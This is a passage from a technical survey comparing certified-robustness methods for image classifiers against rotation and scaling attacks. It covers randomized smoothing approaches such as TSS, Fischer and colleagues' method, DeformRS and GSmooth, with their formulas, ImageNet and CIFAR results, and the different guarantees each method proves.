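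Only the proof uses the grid. A deployed system smooths the picture it receives with pixel noise and does not rotate it. Its base classifier must still recognise rotated pictures under heavy noise, so Li and colleagues took a ResNet-50 already trained to withstand Gaussian noise and fine-tuned it for two epochs on images rotated by random angles within ±35°, with pixel noise of σ = 0.5 and small random brightness changes. During training, they also penalised inconsistent predictions on different noisy copies of an image.

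### Bounding the distance to the nearest grid angle

Step 4 is the difficult one. Li and colleagues call the distance in this step the maximum interpolation error, although part of it comes from the change of angle itself and would remain even with perfect resampling. Measuring the distance at a finite set of angles isn't enough, because it could be larger between them, so the method also needs a limit on how fast the distance can change with angle.

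Let *a* and *b* be the ends of the attack range, and let α_*i* be the grid angles. Define

*g*_*i*(α) = ‖φ(*x*, α) − φ(*x*, α_*i*)‖²,

the squared distance from the picture at angle α to the picture at grid angle α_*i*. Between each pair of neighbouring grid angles, Li and colleagues place a second, finer set of *n* angles, γ₁ to γ_*n*, and measure the squared distances there. Their bound for the gap between α_*i* and α_(*i*+1) is

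*M*_*i* = ½ max_*j* min{*g*_*i*(γ_*j*) + *g*_*i*(γ_(*j*+1)), *g*_(*i*+1)(γ_*j*) + *g*_(*i*+1)(γ_(*j*+1))} + *L*(*b* − *a*)/((*N* − 1)(*n* − 1)).

The first part averages the squared distances at two neighbouring fine angles, using whichever of the two grid pictures is closer, and takes the largest such average over the gap. The second part is a safety margin for the angles between the fine ones. *L* is a Lipschitz constant, meaning that *g*_*i* can change by at most *L* per unit of angle. The square root of the largest *M*_*i* is the distance bound that step 5 compares with *R*.

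The averaging works because *g* can climb from either end of a step of length *h* at a slope of at most *L*, so within the step it can't exceed the average of its known values at the two ends by more than *Lh*/2. Here *h* is (*b* − *a*)/((*N* − 1)(*n* − 1)), so the formula's margin of *Lh* is twice this bound.

#### The Lipschitz constant

We can find *L* by following one pixel of the rotated picture. Its colour comes from a source point in the original, which moves along a circle around the centre as the angle changes. If the pixel is *d* pixels from the centre, the source point travels *d* pixels per radian, so pixels near the rim change fastest.

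Two more quantities depend on the picture. Let *m*_Δ be the largest difference in colour among any four neighbouring pixels that the source point passes between, and let *m̄* be the highest colour value it meets. A smooth patch of sky has a small *m*_Δ, while a striped shirt has a large one. Li and colleagues give the constant for rotation as the sum of

2 · *d* · *m*_Δ · *m̄*

over all pixels and the three colour channels, taken for the gap between grid angles where the sum is largest.

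The proof contains two slips that partly cancel. It overstates the speed of the source point by a factor of √2 and later drops a factor of 2, so it gets 2 instead of 2√2. The distance bound is still valid because its margin is twice as large as necessary and the missing factor is only √2. One formula in the appendix halves the margin, and the proof would not hold with that version. The pseudocode for rotation uses the full margin.

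#### Why two levels

With a single grid, making the bound tight would require more angles, each with its own vote over as many as 10,000 noisy copies. The fine angles require only rotating the picture and measuring a distance, which takes far less computation than running a neural network thousands of times.

With 556 grid angles and 200 fine angles per gap, the computer measures distances at about 110,000 angles but takes a vote at only 556. At 10,000 copies per vote, that is at most 5.6 million classifications instead of 1.1 billion. The distance bound doesn't depend on the classifier, so researchers can compute it once for a test set and reuse it for every model they certify.

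### The black border

Rotating a square picture pushes its corners out of the frame and leaves empty areas that the software has to fill. As the angle changes, a pixel near a corner can switch abruptly from picture to filling, and no Lipschitz constant can bound such a jump.

Li and colleagues remove the problem by blackening every pixel outside the largest circle that fits in the picture. For a 224×224 image, the circle has a radius of 111.5 pixels, and the mask hides about 22% of the area. The source points of the remaining pixels never leave the circle, so those pixels' colours change continuously.

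The system applies this mask to every picture it receives, so the certificate holds whatever the attacker puts in the corners, whether black, a mirror image or, with a tilted camera, real scenery. But a tilted camera also samples the scene afresh instead of interpolating between stored pixels, and the rotation certificate does not cover that difference.

Scaling needs a different treatment. The attacker multiplies the picture's height and width by a factor between 0.7 and 1.3, and a factor below 1 leaves a black frame around the shrunken picture. As the factor falls, whole rows and columns turn black at once, which makes the pixel values jump. In a 224×224 image, these jumps occur at no more than 448 factors (the height plus the width). Li and colleagues choose a grid of factors fine enough that at most one jump falls between neighboring factors, then bound the distance separately on each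 side of the jump.

As the scaling factor changes, a pixel's source point moves towards or away from the centre at a speed of *d* divided by the square of the factor. The published Lipschitz constant is the sum of √2 · *d* · *m*_Δ · *m̄*/*a*², where *a* is the smallest factor, 0.7. The proof again drops a factor of 2, which the doubled margin in the distance bound exactly offsets.

The scaling certificate assumes that the frame around a shrunken image is black. A system could handle frames with other content by blackening every part of the image that the strongest shrinking might leave empty. At a scaling factor of 0.7, this would keep only the central 49% of each image's area, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that it would lower accuracy on unaltered images.

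### Early stopping

Certification only requires the radius at each grid angle to exceed the distance bound, so Li and colleagues draw the noisy copies in batches and update the lower confidence bound on the vote after each batch. They move to the next grid angle as soon as the radius is large enough. If 10,000 copies don't suffice at some angle, the certificate fails and the remaining angles needn't be checked. An image with a lopsided vote at every angle needs only a small part of the full sampling budget.

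Checking after every batch raises the chance of a false certificate, because a lucky streak at any one check is enough to pass. With batches of 128, there are about 80 checks per angle. The procedure offsets this by allowing each check an error probability of only 0.001/*N*, where *N* is the number of grid angles. A false certificate must pass at the particular grid angle where the true radius is too small, which happens with probability at most about 80 × 0.001/*N*. This is below the stated 0.1% for any grid with more than 80 angles.

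### A worked example

Li and colleagues list grid sizes and average distance bounds for CIFAR-10 images rotated within ±10°. The radius σΦ⁻¹(*p*) must exceed the distance bound, so the last column gives the required vote share, calculated as *p* = Φ(bound/σ) for pixel noise with σ = 0.12.

| Grid angles | Fine angles per gap | Average distance bound | Time to compute the bound | Vote share needed at every grid angle |
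|---|---|---|---|---|
| 556 | 200 | 0.131 | 1.97 s | 86.2% |
| 56 | 2,000 | 0.322 | 1.90 s | 99.6% |
| 56 | 200 | 0.499 | 0.27 s | 99.998% |

With 556 grid angles, neighbouring angles are 0.036° apart. Dividing the bound of 0.131 by 0.12 gives 1.09, and Φ(1.09) is about 0.862. A classifier that correctly labels nine out of ten noisy copies at every grid angle exceeds this threshold, so it would qualify for the certificate.

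With 56 grid angles, the spacing is 0.36°, and the same classifier fails. In the last row, no classifier can succeed on an average image, because even if all 10,000 copies agree, the confidence bound supports a radius of only 3.06σ, or 0.37, which is less than 0.499. Some smooth images still pass because their distance bounds are below average.

The first two settings take the same time and measure distances at nearly the same number of angles, about 110,000, so their safety margins are about equal. The third setting's margin is ten times as large. The squared bounds in the last two rows, 0.104 and 0.249, give an estimate of roughly 0.016 for the margin in the finer settings.

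The squared bound in the first row is only 0.017, so almost all of it is margin. The images halfway between grid angles are about 0.03 from their neighbours, but the proof has to allow for 0.131. Using more fine angles would remove most of this excess without any additional votes. By the same estimate, 2,000 fine angles between each pair of adjacent grid angles would lower the bound to about 0.05, with roughly ten times the computation.

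### Results on ImageNet

Li and colleagues certified 500 ImageNet images with σ = 0.5. Every row of the table covers all combinations of changes within the stated ranges. The times are averages per image on one Tesla T4 graphics card and a 24-core processor.

| Attack range | Benign accuracy | Certified accuracy | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation ±30° | 46.2% | 30.4% | 2,358 s |
| Rotation ±30°, brightness ±20% | 45.8% | 26.8% | 2,476 s |
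| Rotation ±30°, brightness ±20%, ℓ2 change up to 0.05 | 45.8% | 26.6% | 3,464 s |
| Scaling ±30% | 50.8% | 26.4% | 1,201 s |
| Scaling ±30%, brightness ±30% | 50.8% | 23.4% | 1,402 s |
| Scaling ±30%, brightness ±30%, ℓ2 change up to 0.05 | 50.8% | 22.6% | 1,658 s |

In the rotation test, the smoothed classifier mislabelled 269 of the 500 images even without rotation. It labelled the other 231 correctly, and 152 of those were certified. Most of the shortfall from 100% certified accuracy therefore comes from ordinary misclassification, not from failure to certify correct labels. The undefended network labels 74.4% of the same images correctly, so the defence lowers benign accuracy by 28 percentage points. Brightness smoothing lowers it by only 2 points, because it varies one number and leaves the picture's details intact. Pixel noise with σ = 0.5, on a colour scale from 0 to 1, obscures much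 of that detail.

Scaling has a higher benign accuracy than rotation but a lower certified accuracy. For scaling, 52% of the correctly labelled images receive a certificate, compared with 66% for rotation. The jumps at the black frame may account for some of this gap, since they increase the distance between neighbouring grid images.

#### Adding brightness and small pixel changes

For the combined attacks, the smoothed classifier also brightens or darkens each noisy copy by a random amount with standard deviation σ_*b*. If the distance bound is *M*, the attacker may change the brightness by up to *b*₀ and may also add any pixel pattern with an ℓ2 length of up to *r*, the condition becomes

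*R* > √((*M* + *r*)² + (σ*b*₀/σ_*b*)²).

The grid and the distance bound do not change. In the rotation experiment, σ_*b* and *b*₀ are both 0.2, so the brightness term equals σ. Even if the distance bound were zero, the classifier would need 84.1% of the vote at every grid angle. This requirement removes 18 of the 152 certificates.

The additional ℓ2 change of 0.05 removes just one more. Li and colleagues include it to represent an attacker who rotates the image imprecisely. But saving a 224×224 picture with masked corners in an ordinary 8-bit file typically introduces rounding errors that add up to an ℓ2 distance of about 0.39, nearly eight times that allowance, so Muravev and Petiushko's objection about rounding also applies to rotation. The problem is easier to fix here than for gamma correction, because the formula accepts any *r*, and an image whose radius is well above its distance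 bound may already be safe. The published certified accuracies do not include an allowance as large as 0.39.

#### Ranges beyond ±30°

Certified accuracy declines gradually as the allowed rotation range widens. With brightness changes of ±20%, it is 26.8% for rotations within ±30°, 26.2% within ±35° and 21.8% within ±45°, although training included no rotation above 35°. Certified accuracy is more sensitive to the scaling range. With brightness changes of ±30%, it falls from 23.4% for scaling within ±30% to 18.4% within ±40% and 11.6% within ±50%.

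#### Running time

Li and colleagues summarise their ImageNet certification times as around 200 to 2,000 seconds per image, but their averages for rotation are higher, at 39 minutes for rotation alone and 58 minutes with brightness and ℓ2 changes. At 39 minutes each, certifying the 500 images against rotation took almost 14 days of computing, and all 50,000 validation images would take 3.7 years on the same machine. A brightness certificate takes 45 seconds because it requires only one vote, while rotation requires one at every grid angle.

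### The choice of noise

As with translation and blur, the amount of noise strongly affects the result. Li and colleagues trained and certified separate classifiers at three levels of pixel noise.

| σ | Rotation ±30°: benign | Rotation ±30°: certified | Scaling ±30%: benign | Scaling ±30%: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 55.6% | 9.8% | 58.8% | 7.2% |
| 0.5 | 46.2% | 30.4% | 50.8% | 26.4% |
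| 1.0 | 32.2% | 20.0% | 33.8% | 17.4% |

At σ = 0.25 the classifier recognises more images, but only 18% of those it labels correctly without an attack receive a rotation certificate. One reason is that sampling 10,000 copies per vote at the stricter confidence level limits the radius to about 3σ, which is 0.75 here. Any image whose distance bound is larger fails automatically, and one whose bound is slightly smaller needs a nearly unanimous vote at every angle.

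Doubling σ to 0.5 doubles the limit and raises the share of correctly labelled images with a certificate to 66%. Doubling σ again to 1.0 lowers the share to 62%, presumably because the noise hides so much that the votes become less lopsided. Benign accuracy keeps falling, and certified accuracy falls with it.

The best σ also depends on the grid, because a finer grid lowers the distance bound, so a smaller radius suffices and less noise is needed. Li and colleagues observed this on CIFAR-10, where 2,000 fine angles per gap instead of 200 raised certified accuracy at σ = 0.05 from 42.0% to 70.2%. The 9.8% for ImageNet at σ = 0.25 may therefore be due as much to the computing budget as to the classifier. That classifier labels 55.6% of unaltered images correctly, so it has more room for improvement than the one that produced the 30.4%. Li and colleagues also say they did not tune the training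 or the noise levels, and they expect better training to raise their results.

### Later results for the same attack

A limited search up to December 2026 found no later result that certifies ImageNet images against every rotation within ±30° when the attacker sees the classifier and picks the worst angle. The highest known figure for this threat model is therefore still 30.4%.

*GSmooth* (2022) extends smoothing to transformations that previously had no certificate, such as zoom blur and pixelation, but reports slightly lower accuracy than TSS on rotation and scaling. The General Lipschitz method of Korzh and colleagues does not apply to rotation. The newest work, *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026), returns to verifying the network directly. Its tool, Super-DeepG, covers rotation, scaling, shearing and translation, and uses graphics cards to compute bounds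 on the transformed pixels faster.

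## Rotation guarantees that promise something different

For 30.4% of ImageNet test images, TSS certifies that the classifier still returns the correct class after an attacker rotates the image by any angle within ±30° and resamples it with bilinear interpolation. Other smoothing methods report certified accuracies between 6% and 39% on rotated ImageNet images, but each gives a different guarantee, for example in how the attacker picks the angle or which image the classifier works from.

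### Guarantees for a test set and for a received picture

Fischer and colleagues distinguish two kinds of guarantee. For a distributional guarantee, researchers certify clean test images in advance, and the certified share indicates what to expect on new images from the same source. An individual guarantee applies to one image that a running system has received and an attacker may already have altered. It proves that the system gives this image the same class as the original, which the system never sees.

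For small pixel changes, one certificate serves both purposes. If the altered picture lies within distance *r* of the original, the original also lies within *r* of the altered picture, so a certificate of radius *r* around the received picture covers the original too.

Rotation lacks this symmetry. Rotating a picture by 20° and then 20° back does not restore the original, because rotation resamples the pixels. A system that receives the rotated picture could therefore certify all further rotations of it, including 20° back, without covering the original. The TSS proof starts from the clean image, so its guarantee is distributional.

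### Smoothing over angles with an allowance for resampling

Fischer and colleagues use random rotations as smoothing noise and account for the interpolation error separately. Suppose the attacker rotates the image *x* by α and the system then rotates the result by a random angle β. The system votes on φ(φ(*x*, α), β), while the additive rule requires a vote on φ(*x*, α + β). If the ℓ2 distance between these two images never exceeds *E*, a classifier with a certified radius of at least *E* gives both the same label. The attack then affects the vote only by shifting the random angles by α.

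The smoothed classifier therefore works at two levels:

1. Rotate the received picture by a random angle drawn from a Gaussian distribution, with a standard deviation of 30° in the ImageNet tests.
2. Label the rotated picture with an inner classifier smoothed by Gaussian pixel noise. If its certified radius is below *E*, count the vote as wrong.
3. Repeat this for 50 or 200 random angles and return the most frequent label.

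Let *p* be the lower confidence bound on the winner's vote share, and let ρ be the largest share of random angles at which the resampling error may exceed *E*. The certified angle is then 30° × Φ⁻¹(*p* − ρ), so certifying ±30° requires *p* − ρ to be at least 84.1%.

The TSS rotation figures leave out 8-bit rounding errors, but Fischer and colleagues include them in *E*. To keep *E* small, they blur every picture slightly and mask everything outside a central circle.

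They obtain *E* in two ways. The first uses a single value for the whole dataset, set slightly above the errors seen in a sample of 1,000 images. They then check on 1,000 images how often this value is large enough, and the guarantee for a new image holds only with that probability, *q*. This method also works on received pictures. The second method estimates a separate *E* for each test image. These values are smaller, averaging 0.86 on ImageNet, but the method needs the clean image and so provides only a distributional guarantee.

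Either way, *E* should cover every angle the attacker might choose. On small images, Fischer and colleagues ensured this with interval arithmetic, which bounds the error over a whole range of angles at once. This was too slow on ImageNet, so they used the largest error at 10 random angles instead. Formally, the ImageNet certificates therefore cover only random attacks, not an attacker who searches for the worst angle. They acknowledge this restriction, but found that the full method gives similar values.

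#### The figures before and after a correction

The NeurIPS 2020 version of the paper gives 73% provable accuracy for rotations up to ±30° on Restricted ImageNet, a 10-class subset of ImageNet. Linyi Li and Maurice Weber, two of the TSS researchers, pointed out a bug in the implementation, and Fischer and colleagues got different results after fixing it. The 73% also appears to be the share of images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with any certified angle, however small. For these images, the conference version gives a median certified angle of 30° and a lower quartile of about 12°. If this reading of the 73% is right, only between 37% and 55% of all test images had a certificate for the full ±30°.

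The corrected version lists certified accuracy at each angle. The last two rows use a separate *E* for each image.

| Dataset | *E* | Share of images for which *E* holds (*q*) | Random rotations per vote | Certified at 0° | Certified at ±30° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 1.20 | 97% | 50 | 74% | 61% |
| Restricted ImageNet | 1.35 | 99% | 50 | 64% | 50% |
| ImageNet | 0.95 | 75% | 50 | 30% | 12% |
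| ImageNet | 1.20 | 97% | 50 | 23% | 9% |
| ImageNet | 1.35 | 99% | 50 | 16% | 6% |
| ImageNet | 0.86 on average | separate *E* per image | 50 | 31% | 11% |
| ImageNet | 0.86 on average | separate *E* per image | 200 | 32% | 16% |

Restricted ImageNet is much easier because the classifier has to tell apart only 10 classes instead of 1,000. The base classifier labels 78% of its unaltered images correctly, compared with 38% on full ImageNet. Both tests use the same image size and the same resampling allowance (*E* = 1.20), yet certified accuracy at ±30° is 61% on Restricted ImageNet and 9% on full ImageNet. Fischer and colleagues conclude that the base classifier's robustness, not image size, limits their method.

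The *q* column matters for interpreting the ImageNet rows. With *E* = 0.95, the bound may fail for up to 25% of all images. Only 12% of images receive a certificate, so the bound could in principle fail for every certified image. With *E* = 1.20, it may fail for at most 3% of images, so at least 6% of all images have a valid certificate against random angles.

The highest result on full ImageNet is therefore 16%, against a weaker attacker than TSS allows. More random rotations help because they tighten the confidence bound. A certificate for ±30° requires at least 49 of the 50 votes to agree with 50 rotations, but only a little over 90% with 200. The two settings also use different amounts of pixel noise, so the extra rotations may not explain the whole increase from 11% to 16%. Each rotation needs its own vote over 2,500 noisy copies, and smoothing one image takes about 100 seconds with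 50 rotations and 400 with 200.

The guarantee also assumes that the attacker's software uses bilinear interpolation. With bicubic interpolation, which computes each new pixel from 16 neighbours instead of four, *E* = 1.20 holds for only 28% of ImageNet images. An *E* of 2.50 would cover 99%, but Fischer and colleagues consider that too large for the inner classifier.

#### Working back to the original picture

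Fischer and colleagues compute limits on what the original picture could have been, so that they can give an individual guarantee without a dataset-wide *E*. Each pixel of the received picture is a weighted average of four original pixels. The weights depend on the unknown angle, but a narrow range of angles confines the source point to a small box. The method solves the averaging formula for one of the four pixels and lets the other three take any value from 0 to 1, which gives an interval for the first.

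In the paper's example, the angle lies between 23° and 26°, and one received pixel limits an original pixel to values between 0.72 and 2.48. Combining this with the limits from neighbouring received pixels and the largest possible value of 1 narrows the interval to between 0.73 and 1. The method then repeats the calculation with these narrower intervals in place of the range from 0 to 1. If some pixel has no possible value left, the true angle lies outside the range of angles being tested, so the method can discard that range. It then uses the remaining possible originals to compute an *E* that covers the true one.

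On MNIST, a dataset of small handwritten digits, Fischer and colleagues attacked images with rotations within ±10°. Their classifier labelled 82% of the attacked images correctly, and for 81% they could prove that the attacked image had the same class as its original. They have no individual guarantee of this kind for ImageNet because the intervals are still too wide. The estimated *E* is around 40, while the inner classifier can handle at most about 2. Fischer and colleagues see room for improvement, since a person can still easily recognise the reconstructed picture.

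### A changed angle applied to an unchanged picture

*DeformRS* (Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues, 2021) also smooths over the rotation angle, but makes no allowance for resampling. It doesn't need one because of how it defines the smoothed classifier. It reports 39% certified accuracy on ImageNet for rotations within ±10°.

The classifier takes two inputs, an image *x* and an angle θ. It draws random angles β, rotates *x* once by θ + β for each, and averages the base classifier's predictions on the rotated images, written φ(*x*, θ + β) in the notation used for TSS. The certificate proves that the answer stays the same when the attacker changes θ from 0 to some angle α and leaves *x* unchanged.

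For rotation, Alfarra and colleagues draw β uniformly from −λ to λ. Changing θ by α slides this interval along by α, so it loses a share |α|/(2λ) of its length at one end and gains the same share at the other. The top class can therefore lose at most |α|/(2λ) of the vote, and its closest rival can gain at most that much. The answer stays the same as long as

|α| < λ(*p*_A − *p*_B),

where *p*_A and *p*_B bound the shares of the top class and the runner-up. With λ = 108°, certifying ±30° requires a lead of 28 percentage points, or about 64% of the vote if the rest might all go to one rival. The method of Fischer and colleagues needs more than 84% for the same range.

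#### An attacker who submits a resampled picture

The certificate does not cover an attacker who rotates a photograph by 20°, saves it and uploads the file. The system no longer has the original *x* and can only rotate the uploaded picture again, so its vote is over φ(φ(*x*, 20°), β), while the proof covers only φ(*x*, 20° + β). If β is −20°, for example, the proof assumes a perfect copy of the original, but the system gets a blurred copy with missing corners.

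Fischer and colleagues showed that the difference matters in practice. They smoothed ordinary networks over random rotations and calculated certified angles as if rotation were additive. Alfarra and colleagues used the same construction with a different noise distribution and different training. Fischer and colleagues then rotated 30 CIFAR-10 images by random angles within the supposedly certified range. For 10 of the 30, they found a rotation that broke the certificate, even with the corners masked. When they instead rotated each original image once, by the combined angle α + β, no certificate failed.

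In a similar ImageNet test without masking, the certificate failed for one of 30 images, so the problem may be rarer for large images. But testing random angles can miss failures that an attacker might find.

Alfarra and colleagues write that the results of TSS and of Fischer and colleagues are "not directly comparable to ours due to a different threat model". In discussing limitations, they call their certificate more relaxed than a proof about the altered pictures. They see it as useful for simulators and generative models, where an attacker controls the parameters of a scene. Even there, the classifier would need access to the simulator to obtain new pictures at random angles around the one the attacker chose. A classifier that receives only a finished picture still faces the resampling problem.

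#### What the 39% adds

For ±30°, the best usable figure from Alfarra and colleagues is 34.8%, with λ = 108°. One row of their results gives 36.8%, but it cannot be correct as printed because it is labelled λ = 90° and lists certificates for rotations up to 180°, although the formula never gives a certified angle above λ.

The 34.8% for DeformRS is higher than the 30.4% for TSS, but the task is easier because DeformRS adds no pixel noise, whereas the TSS classifier has to withstand a lot of it. DeformRS labels only 40.0% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 46.2% for TSS, but it certifies 87% of its correct answers for ±30°. Certification is also fast because it takes one vote per image instead of one at every grid angle. In a comparison on CIFAR-10, it was about 37 times as fast as TSS.

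The same distinction applies to the other transformations in the paper. Certified accuracy on ImageNet is 34.0% for scaling within ±30%, where the guarantee again covers changes to the parameter but not to the image. For translations of up to 5 pixels it is 48.2%, below the 63.3% that Alfarra and colleagues list for TSS. They attribute the gap to poor training of the base classifier, which labels only about half of the images correctly before any translation.

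Smoothing over parameters can also cover many transformations at once. Alfarra and colleagues certify all affine changes (any mix of rotation, scaling, shearing and shifting) by adding noise to the six numbers that describe such a change. The certified region is a ball in these six numbers, and a rotation by θ lies at a distance of 2√2 · sin(θ/2) from "no change". On ImageNet, 21.2% of images have a certified radius of 0.20, which corresponds to rotations of up to about 8°. A classifier that smooths only over rotation certifies 39% for ±10°, so covering the other affine changes greatly reduces the share of images that can be certified.

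The most general version adds noise to the position of every pixel separately. This covers any smooth or irregular warping, but only in tiny amounts. On CIFAR-10, about 60% of images have a certified radius of 2 pixels. Shifting a whole 32×32 image by one pixel counts as a distance of 32, because the distance combines the movements of all 1,024 pixels.

### A learned stand-in for the transformation

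*GSmooth* tackles transformations that have no convenient formula, such as zoom blur, which imitates a camera zooming during the exposure, and pixelation. It trains a neural network to imitate the transformation and derives the certificate from the structure of that network. The network has the form

τ(θ, *x*) = *H*(*F*₁(θ) + *F*₂(*x*)).

*F*₂ turns the image into an internal code, *F*₁ turns the strength of the transformation into a code of the same size, and *H* turns their sum back into a picture. Because the two codes are added, the transformation is nearly additive inside the network.

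What remains is the difference between the attack and the smoothing. When the attacker increases the strength, the code of the altered picture changes at some rate. When the smoothing increases the strength, the code changes at a rate fixed by *F*₁. If the two rates were always equal, the attack would only shift the smoothing noise, as with brightness. They usually differ, so *GSmooth* adds a second kind of noise directly to the code, which covers the difference. If *F*₁ is linear and both kinds of noise are Gaussian, with standard deviations σ₁ for the strength and σ₂ for the code, the certified radius is

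Φ⁻¹(*p*)/*M*, where *M* = max √(1/σ₁² + *D*²/σ₂²).

*D* is the size of the difference between the two rates, and the maximum runs over all strengths the attacker may choose. When *D* is zero, the radius is the usual σ₁Φ⁻¹(*p*). For example, with σ₁ = 0.5 and σ₂ = 0.1, increasing *D* from 0 to 0.2 raises *M* from 2 to 2.83 and shrinks the certified radius by 29%.

This certificate applies when the attacker submits an altered picture, because the system runs the received picture through the network again and the formula accounts for both passes. But the certificate is for the imitation, not the real transformation that an attacker would use. *GSmooth* therefore requires that the outputs of the two always be within an ℓ2 distance ε of each other. The certified radius for the real transformation is then larger than *R*(1 − *A*ε), where *R* is the radius for the imitation and *A* depends on how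 strongly the network's layers react to changes in their inputs.

The guarantee therefore depends on ε and *M* not being underestimated. Both are maxima over a continuous range of strengths, so checking a finite number of strengths can underestimate them. TSS avoids this problem with a Lipschitz constant derived from the rotation formula, but no such formula exists for zoom blur.

The experiments cover MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but not ImageNet. The table gives the certified accuracies after the correction for ε.

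| Transformation | Attack range | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TSS on the same two datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | ±10° | 65.6% | 33.2% | 70.6% and 36.7% |
| Scaling | ±30% | 54.3% | 31.2% | 58.8% and 37.8% |
| Zoom blur | strength below 0.5 | 44.6% | 14.2% | no result |
| Pixelation | strength below 0.5 | 45.3% | 30.2% | no result |
| Defocus blur | strength below 5 | 25.0% | 13.1% | no result |

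*GSmooth* attributes its lower results on rotation to the more precise Lipschitz bound in TSS. Its main contribution is certifying the three transformations in the lower rows, which TSS does not certify. Accuracy under an adaptive attack is consistent with the certificates. For pixelation on CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack is 49.2%, about four points above the certified figure.

Larger images would make the error bound harder to meet. An average imitation error of 0.01 per colour value adds up to an ℓ2 distance of about 0.55 on a CIFAR-10 image and 3.9 on a 224×224 image. The formula gives no guarantee if *A*ε reaches 1.

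### Noise that follows an image's neighbours

TSS, DeformRS and GSmooth all start from a predefined transformation. Niazi and colleagues instead derive the changes to cover from the data. For each input, their method, Randomized Manifold Smoothing, finds the 500 most similar training examples and measures how they vary. A principal component analysis then splits this variation into perpendicular directions, each with its own variance. The smoothing noise is stronger in directions where the neighbours differ more, and there is none outside the directions they span.

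If *s* is the neighbours' standard deviation in some direction, the certificate extends a distance of σ*s*Φ⁻¹(*p*) in that direction. The certified region is an ellipsoid around the input. It has no thickness in the directions without noise, where the neighbours do not vary, so even a tiny change in one of those directions falls outside the guarantee. Rotating a photograph usually changes it in at least one such direction, so this certificate does not imply one for rotation.

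The proof also keeps the shape of the noise fixed. It compares the votes on the original and an altered input, using the original's neighbours for both. A running system that receives only the altered input would look up that input's neighbours and might draw noise of a different shape. As with DeformRS, the proof applies to a classifier that still has information about the original after the attack.

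#### The ImageNet test

Niazi and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a network that turns an image into a long list of concept strengths, most of them zero. They added noise to this list, rather than to the ImageNet pictures, and classified the result. The attacker in this test changes concept strengths, and one cannot tell from the certificate which changes to the picture would produce them.

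| σ | Ordinary smoothing | Manifold smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 67.1% | 68.1% |
| 0.05 | 64.0% | 68.1% |
| 0.10 | 45.8% | 68.6% |
| 0.50 | 0.0% | 63.8% |
| 1.00 | 0.0% | 47.2% |

This test probably included more images than the 100 used for the paper's other main results, because 68.6% and 45.8% of 100 are not whole numbers.

These percentages count every image for which the smoothed classifier returns the correct class with a certified region of any size, so they don't refer to a set attack range. With 100 noisy copies, 66 votes for the correct class are enough, even though the resulting region is tiny. TSS's 30.4% counts only images that are safe over the full ±30°.

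#### Why equal σ does not mean an equal region

Ordinary smoothing uses σ as the standard deviation of the noise in every direction, while manifold smoothing uses it as a multiplier on the neighbours' own variation. Niazi and colleagues point out that the same σ can therefore produce changes of different sizes in the two methods.

In one of the paper's examples, at σ = 1.0, ordinary noise moved an image's list of concepts by a distance of 90.27, and manifold noise moved it by 5.15. If that image is typical, the 68.6% result at σ = 0.10 comes from manifold noise with a length of about 0.5, and the 45.8% result comes from ordinary noise with a length of about 9. Ordinary smoothing would need a σ of roughly 0.006 to produce noise as short as 0.5. The smallest σ tested was 0.02, where the two methods differ by one percentage point.

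The certified regions differ in a similar way. A noise length of 5.15 means the neighbours' variances add up to about 26.5, so at most 26 directions can have a variance above 1. For the same σ and vote share, the ellipsoid reaches further than the ordinary ball only in those directions. It is narrower in the hundreds of others and has no width outside the neighbours' directions.

Matching the noise lengths gives a fairer comparison. Manifold noise at σ = 1.0 is about as long as ordinary noise at σ = 0.057. Near these settings, certified accuracy is 47.2% for manifold smoothing and 64.0% for ordinary smoothing, which reverses the ranking. But for equal vote shares, the ellipsoid extends about four times as far as the ball in an average neighbour direction. Neither region contains the other, so these accuracies alone don't show which guarantee is stronger. Niazi and colleagues also ran tests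 with matched noise lengths and concluded that confining the noise to the neighbours' directions is an important part of the method's advantage, and that scaling the noise to the observed variation helps further.

The method outperforms ordinary smoothing on pictures of aligned faces. When classifying celebrity photographs as smiling or not smiling, with noise added to the pixels, it certifies 86% of images at σ = 1.0. Ordinary smoothing at that setting labels every image "not smiling" and scores 45%. Niazi and colleagues caution that their approach suits aligned images better than ordinary photographs, where the same object can appear anywhere in the frame.

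### The statements side by side

| Method | Statement proved | Dataset | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSS | Correct for every angle within ±30° when the attacker submits the resampled picture | ImageNet | 30.4% |
| Fischer and colleagues, one *E* for the dataset | Correct for random angles within ±30°, if *E* holds for the image (at least 97% of images) | Restricted ImageNet | 61% |
| Fischer and colleagues, one *E* for the dataset | The same statement | ImageNet | 9% |
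| Fischer and colleagues, separate *E* per image | Correct for random angles within ±30° | ImageNet | 16% |
| Fischer and colleagues, working back to the original | A received picture has the same class as its unseen original, for rotations within ±10° | MNIST | 81% of attacked images |
| DeformRS | Correct for every angle within ±10° when the classifier can still rotate the original | ImageNet | 39.0% |
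| DeformRS | The same statement for ±30° | ImageNet | 34.8% |
| *GSmooth* | Correct for every angle within ±10°, if the learned imitation stays within its error bound | CIFAR-10 | 65.6% |
| *GSmooth* | Correct for zoom blur with a strength below 0.5, on the same condition | CIFAR-10 | 44.6% |
| Randomized Manifold Smoothing, σ = 0.10 | Correct within some ellipsoid of concept changes, of any size, with the noise shape fixed at the original | ImageNet, as concept strengths | 68.6% |

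## Verification by bound propagation and why it stops short of ImageNet

The rotation certificates in the last two sections all depend on votes over random copies of an image. A deterministic verifier certifies the ordinary network without voting. One such verifier certifies 98% of MNIST digits against rotations within ±30°, but only 18% of Tiny ImageNet images against rotations within ±5°. None of the verifiers in this section has a sound result for rotation on ImageNet.

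### From angles to class scores

To certify one image, a verifier of this kind works as follows.

1. Split the range of angles into short intervals, such as 60 intervals of 1° for ±30°.
2. For each interval, enclose every colour value of the rotated picture between two linear functions of the angle. If *g*(θ) is the value at angle θ, this means finding numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* with *a*θ + *b* ≤ *g*(θ) ≤ *c*θ + *d* throughout the interval.
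3. Pass these bounds through the network, layer by layer, to get bounds on the class scores.
4. Check that the lowest possible score of the correct class is above the highest possible score of every other class.

The image receives a certificate if every interval passes the check.

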